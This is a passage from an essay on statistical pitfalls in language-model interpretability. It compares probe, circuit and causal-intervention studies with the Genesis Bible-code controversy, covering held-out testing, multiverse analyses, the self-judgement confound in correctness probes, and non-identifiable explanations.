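Another remedy is to make the choices on one set of data and test them on another. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tried six steering strengths, chose among them using five instructions, and measured the effect on five others, which is a small test set. A strength that did well on the first five by luck has no advantage on the other five, so the result needs no correction for having tried six.

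The new data also have to differ enough from the training data. Shi's probe for rule and consequence questions was 100% accurate on held-out test items, but those items used the same templates as the training items. On 32 newly written questions, it got only 19 right (59.4%), which is within the range expected from guessing. A simple keyword detector got 75%.

Qin and colleagues ran a more demanding version of this check. They built the axis from seven subject areas, such as housing and education, and tested it on an eighth, giving the model the same text in every role. The average rank correlation was 0.925 in Qwen and 1.000 in Llama. Each test had only five levels to order, so a single correlation would mean little, but the result held across eight subject areas. This is better evidence for the order than any of the shuffles in the table.

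### Thousands of defensible analyses

Researchers can also vary their choices deliberately to see whether the result changes, as McKay and colleagues did with the Genesis experiment. Qin and colleagues identified ten roles whose level was debatable, such as a school board member, and tried all 26,244 combinations of plausible levels for them. The average positions of the five levels stayed in order every time. This suggests that the order doesn't depend on how those ten roles were labelled, although moving ten roles out of 75 was unlikely to change the averages much.

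Other results are more fragile. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied circuits, subsets of a network's connections that supposedly explain a behaviour. They reran the search for a circuit on 100 resamples of the input data, and also varied the prompts and the method's settings. Small changes often led to very different circuits, so they recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how stable their circuits are.

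In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) preregistered a much larger set of variations on a single task. GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including the method for finding the circuit and the measure of how well it works, using only options from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and how many parts of the network it depended on.

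Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two analyses picked at random from these 7,561 led to different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depended on many parts, mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that it depended on a few parts, mainly in late layers.

The 73% figure overstates the conflict. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 can differ without contradicting each other, because the small one may be the most important part of the large one. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the claim about layers, the disagreement fell to 27%. But the largest circuits lower that figure, because they include almost every part of the network and so all lead to the same claim. For same-size circuits of up to 2,000 connections, the original claims still differed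 in 34% to 58% of pairs, depending on the size.

The measure of success was the most influential of the seven choices, but if everyone had used the same one, the overall disagreement would have fallen only from 73% to 59%. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference. A researcher who checked the result only by changing the seed would probably have missed most of the disagreement.

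Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of connections. With size held fixed, claims based on the random sets disagreed about the layers 38% of the time, compared with 27% for the real circuits, so the real circuits carried some information about the network. Before size was controlled, the random sets had seemed more stable, with 68% disagreement against 73%, but only because large random sets all led to the same claim. Although the real circuits passed the size-matched null test, two competent analysts could still have used them to place the same behaviour at opposite ends of the model.

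## Where the comparison with the Bible code fails

The Genesis experiment and the activation studies use the same form of argument on very different subjects. Some of the differences make a claim about activations easier to believe than a claim that rabbis' names are hidden in Genesis, but others make passing a null test less informative for a claim about activations.

### Everyone agrees that a network has structure

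Chance was a serious alternative explanation in the Genesis case. If the book has no code, the letters picked out at equal intervals are arbitrary, and a good rank in a fair test would have been remarkable. A trained network certainly has structure, since training on enormous amounts of text shaped its weights, so we learn little by rejecting "no structure". The alternative explanation to worry about in a network is a more mundane signal that usually accompanies the interesting one.

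Probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct are a good example. Researchers hope these probes will detect truth, but a model asked to check its own answers usually endorses the correct ones and rejects the wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness could be detecting the model's self-judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from self-judgement.

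Four language models answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a film role. Lu sampled eight answers to each question and kept one correct and one wrong answer where both existed. Lu then asked the model whether it believed each answer, and kept the pair only if the model gave at least 70% probability to "yes" or to "no" for each one. The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model received the follow-up question.

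The useful cases are correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction for correctness should score the correct answers higher, and a direction for self-judgement should score the endorsed ones higher.

Lu first built each direction the usual way, by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, without using the model's judgements of its own answers. Lu then tested the directions built from maths answers on film answers, and vice versa. In all eight tests, wrong answers the model had endorsed tended to rank above correct answers it had rejected, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874.

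Part of the reason is that the models endorsed correct answers more often. In maths, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its correct answers in the sample and 75% of its wrong ones, so the difference between the averages includes some self-judgement. To remove this, Lu computed the correct-minus-wrong difference separately for endorsed and rejected answers and gave the two equal weight:

correctness direction = ½[(μ_CE − μ_WE) + (μ_CR − μ_WR)]

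self-judgement direction = ½[(μ_CE − μ_CR) + (μ_WE − μ_WR)]

Here μ is the average activation of a group, C and W stand for correct and wrong, and E and R stand for endorsed and rejected. In all eight tests, the self-judgement direction did better than guessing at ranking endorsed answers above rejected ones (0.572 to 0.928), while the correctness direction did worse than guessing at ranking correct answers above wrong ones (0.167 to 0.441). The yes-or-no labels may be too coarse, because if models endorse correct answers more firmly than wrong ones, some self-judgement would remain after the balancing.

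These directions easily passed their null tests. The statistic, the first AUROC minus the second, ranged from 0.138 to 0.761. In each test, Lu compared it with the values from 100 pairs of random directions and from 100 shuffles of the labels. Both kinds of null averaged about zero, and no null value reached the real one, so p was 1/101 every time.

The statistic is large even when both directions track self-judgement. The model rejected every correct answer in these cases, so an AUROC of 0.222 for correctness equals 0.778 for self-judgement. Llama-3.1-8B had this result when the directions were transferred from maths to films, and it contributed to one of the largest gaps, 0.601. The nulls rule out luck and arbitrary directions, but they can't show that the direction named "correctness" is misnamed.

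Matching the examples also ruled out length as the explanation for the gap. The two kinds of answer sometimes differed in length, so Lu matched them on the total number of tokens in the question and answer, which meant discarding 82% of the answers in one test. The gap stayed positive in all eight tests. It rose from 0.138 to 0.415 in one Llama test and fell from 0.334 to 0.198 in one with OLMo-3-7B, so differences in length had hidden some of the effect in the first and probably inflated it in the second. All eight gaps also stayed positive when Lu adjusted for the probability the model gave each answer.

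"Self-judgement" may be an imprecise name, since a model's verdict could depend on how familiar or fluent an answer is. The activations also still carry some information about correctness. When Lu included all four kinds of answer and compared answers to the same question, scores along the correctness direction rose with correctness, but rose more with self-judgement. On ordinary questions, where correctness and self-judgement mostly agree, a probe using this direction could still appear accurate.

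### How the information could have got there

Researchers know how information gets into activations. Training adjusts the weights so that the network predicts text better, and a network that represents a useful property of the text will usually predict better than one that doesn't. Genesis has no comparable route for information about medieval rabbis, because an author would have had to know about them in advance to encode it.

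Prior plausibility matters even if the p-values are sound. Suppose one in a million claims as surprising as the Genesis one is true, and the test detects every true one. At a significance level of 1 in 60,000, chance would still produce about 17 false positives for each real code. Now suppose half of the directions researchers test are real, and a test at the 0.01 level detects 80% of those. Chance would produce only one false positive for every 80 real directions detected. These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest p-value can be adequate evidence for a probe even when a much smaller one is inadequate for a Bible code.

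Training explains why a model might have a direction for correctness, but it explains equally well why the model might have one for a less interesting signal, such as self-judgement.

McKay and colleagues argued that even if someone had put a code into the original text of Genesis, it could not have survived copying. The 1994 experiment used an edition that Koren Publishers released in 1962 and based on several differing sources. Hebrew scribes could write many words with or without vowel letters. The earliest known inscriptions, from the tenth century BC, almost always omit these letters, while every known version of the Hebrew Bible mixes the two spellings. According to the Talmud, full knowledge of the original spellings had been lost by about the fourth century AD.

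The fragments of Genesis among the Dead Sea Scrolls are around 2,000 years old and differ from the present text by between one letter in 1,200 and one in 20. That would be between 65 and 3,900 differences over the 78,064 letters of Genesis. Scholars standardised the text around the eighth to tenth centuries, but no two identical scrolls are known from before the age of printing.

The ELSs that contribute most to the 1994 result together span most of the book, so adding or losing a letter almost anywhere would break at least one of them. When the critics deleted letters at random places, ten deletions weakened the second list's result by an average factor of 4,000, and 50 eliminated it. Ten deletions were enough on average to remove any significance from the first list's result.

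They also ran both lists through other editions and manuscripts. The table gives the smallest of the four permutation ranks, rounded.

| Text of Genesis | Letters that differ from Koren | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koren (used in 1994) | 0 | 0.000038 | 0.0000006 |
| Yemenite | 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0000019 |
| Sassoon | 11 | 0.43 | 0.00023 |
| Venice | 15 | 0.029 | 0.0017 |
| Leningrad Codex | 22 | 0.0076 | 0.0013 |
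| Jerusalem | 35 | 0.0082 | 0.0019 |
| Hilleli | 43 | 0.0021 | 0.00064 |

These differences weaken the result less than random deletions would suggest, partly because they include both added and missing letters, which tend to cancel out. Still, the Koren edition gives the best result for both lists. The Yemenite row is the hardest for believers to explain. Experts think the Yemenite text is more likely to be right in all three places where it differs from Koren, so it is probably closer to the original. Yet using it makes the result about 3 times weaker for the second list and 37 times weaker for the first.

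A result would weaken in other editions whether it came from tuning to the Koren text or from luck in it, so the table doesn't show which happened. A believer could also reply that an author who foresaw the rabbis could have foreseen the Koren edition. No manuscript could refute that, but the believer would have to give up the popular claim that the code belongs to the original text and accept that the author also arranged the copyists' mistakes.

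### One book and any number of networks

Because there is no second Genesis to test, the critics could only look for new words in the same letters. The number of suitable rabbis was also limited. The encyclopedia provided 26 more for Emanuel's second trial.

Networks are much easier to retest, because researchers can write or sample as many new inputs as they like. Lu drew a second set of answers for Qwen2.5-7B. At least one answer changed in 90% of the maths pairs and 59% of the film pairs, and the same pattern appeared. Lu also tested the directions from maths and films, without refitting them, on two standard question sets, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The self-judgement direction ranked endorsed answers higher in all 16 tests, while the correctness direction was below chance in all 16.

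Researchers can also retrain the network from new random starting weights, at least if it is small. The PolyPythias project, for example, covers fifty training runs of language models. Retraining tests the method for finding a direction. The direction itself can't simply be copied to the new network, because that network may represent the same feature in a different orientation.

Researchers who study activations can easily get new data, which is a large advantage over the Genesis experiment, whose main weaknesses were tuning and perhaps luck. A result produced by tuning or luck should not replicate in data that nobody had seen when making the choices, and the rabbis result did not replicate on Emanuel's lists. But a confound can still produce a result that replicates, because the new data usually contain the confound too. The direction built from correctness labels would probably have replicated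 well if a researcher had checked it only on new questions where correctness and self-judgement agreed.

### Changing the activations

An ELS has no effects to test, because moving the letters of a hidden "hammer" would not change how any process runs. But a researcher can change a network's activations, let the network keep running, and see what it outputs. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask readers to imagine sciences of the mind in which anyone could record and alter brain activity without limit. They point out that researchers often already have this access to artificial networks, limited mainly by computing power.

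A claim about activations can fail an ablation test, which the Genesis claim could not. The capitulation direction in Llama-3.1-8B was readable well above its shuffle threshold, but ablating it showed that it had little or no effect of the claimed kind. Being able to run such a test is the best reason to expect more from activation research than from the Bible code.

More ambitious interventions test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. One algorithm for completing "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to" checks whether the giver was named first or second, stores the result as a yes-or-no flag, and outputs the other person's name. To test for the flag, researchers copy the activations that supposedly represent it from a sentence whose giver is named first into the Anna and Tom sentence. If the network uses the flag, it should now answer "Tom" instead of "Anna".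 Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

The flag probably isn't stored in one neuron, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap a few of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. They also have to decide how complicated to let the map be.

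Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on its complexity, some map will make any network match any algorithm for the task perfectly on these swaps. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
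- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network already performs the task correctly.

The second assumption means that no layer loses information about the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can use it to work out what the answer should be. The third means that the map can always produce activations that make the network give this answer. The last is needed because, without a swap, converting activations into new coordinates and back changes nothing, so the network's own answers must already agree with the algorithm's.

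These conditions are fairly mild for a trained language model, although the third can fail in theory. A random network doesn't meet them because it doesn't perform the task, so the evidence about random networks comes from the paper's experiments. That evidence is more troubling than the theorem. On the names task, Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia models with random weights and 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the maps reached perfect accuracy at every size. On a simpler task, judging whether pairs of vectors match, maps trained on a small random network reached over 80%.

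A random network has no algorithm for working out who received the bag, so the map must have learned most of the computation itself, much as a flexible probe can learn a task that the network never performed.

Two further results make the problem less serious. Maps restricted to rotations and reflections, the kind most researchers use, came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained version of the largest model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability at the task. The map's accuracy was also low when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data, whereas a map that had captured a general rule for tracking the giver should have worked with any name.

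Philosophers faced a version of this problem long ago. Geiger and colleagues describe early proposals that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links its states to the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues think questions about which mappings to allow are best studied together with generalisation and prediction, and the failure on new names suggests that this approach is sensible.

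But restricting researchers to simple maps solves only part of the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman, but nothing else in the model uses it, so the model's behavior doesn't change. An alignment map can still use a direction halfway between this neuron's direction and the one that controls singular and plural.

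Each state is a pair (gender, number), where gender is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and number is −0.5 for a singular verb. "The man next to the counter" is (−1, −0.5) and "the woman next to the counter" is (1, −0.5). Along the direction (1, 1)/√2, the two states differ by √2. Swapping the coordinate along this direction from the woman's sentence into the man's therefore adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2, or (1, 1), to the man's state, which becomes (0, 0.5). The number coordinate has changed from −0.5 to 0.5, which could be enough to change "is" to "are".

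The swap makes it look as if the model used gender to choose the verb, which it never does. One component distinguishes men from women, the other changes the verb, and only the map connects them. The paper reports finding such "parasite features" in real language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that behaving like the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

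*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions is not enough to determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

### When several explanations beat the same null

A program usually searches for these maps and directions, so it can repeat the search on networks that lack the signal. The random Pythia models are such a null, and flexible maps found the signal even in them. This kind of test was not possible in the Genesis experiment, because no program could redo a scholar's choice of appellations for every shuffle. The critics did get one historian to redo the work once.

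Even after a perfectly repeated search, several incompatible explanations of a network's behaviour may all fit and all beat the null. This mattered much less in Genesis, where the main dispute was whether the text held any pattern that needed explaining. Statisticians call the problem non-identifiability, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates it with a very small system.

The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. Suppose a researcher looks for the circuit responsible for this by setting everything outside a proposed circuit to 0. The output still equals X if the proposed circuit contains A, B, or both. Only the empty circuit fails, because its output is always 0.

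Three explanations now fit perfectly. Choosing the smallest can't decide between A alone and B alone, because they are equally small and the system treats them identically. It also rules out the correct explanation, which includes both A and B.

A null test wouldn't help either, because all three circuits would pass it. Suppose X is a fair coin toss, and the score is how often a circuit's output equals X. Each circuit scores 100% in the real system, but would score about 50% if A and B carried random bits instead of copies of X.

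Forcing one part to take a particular value does separate them, as the table shows.

| Explanation | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real system | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong but endorsed answers in Lu's study serve a similar purpose, because two explanations that normally agree make different predictions in these cases. More draws from the null would never have produced them.

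In the small system, the researcher knows which parts to force. But in a large network, alternative pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem. Adding more kinds of intervention can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but cannot increase it.

### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers would put less weight on these tests. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a model. An engineer who adds a direction to a model's activations and gets fewer harmful answers may not care whether other directions would also work, or what the direction is called. This view is reasonable, but it has no counterpart in the Bible code, because the code never gave anyone a way to control anything.

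*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares much of this pragmatism but argues that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no null and no estimate of uncertainty. This is right, because random directions can produce a good part of a steering effect, and an edit that does nothing gets half the maximum score on some metrics. An engineer who wants to credit a particular direction with an improvement still has to compare that direction with a null.

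The name of a direction can also matter to the engineer. Suppose a company uses a correctness probe to warn people about wrong answers. If the probe mostly measures the model's judgement of its own answers, it will do well on an ordinary benchmark, because the model judges many of its mistakes to be wrong. But it will tend to miss the wrong answers that the model confidently judges correct, which are the ones people most need to be warned about.
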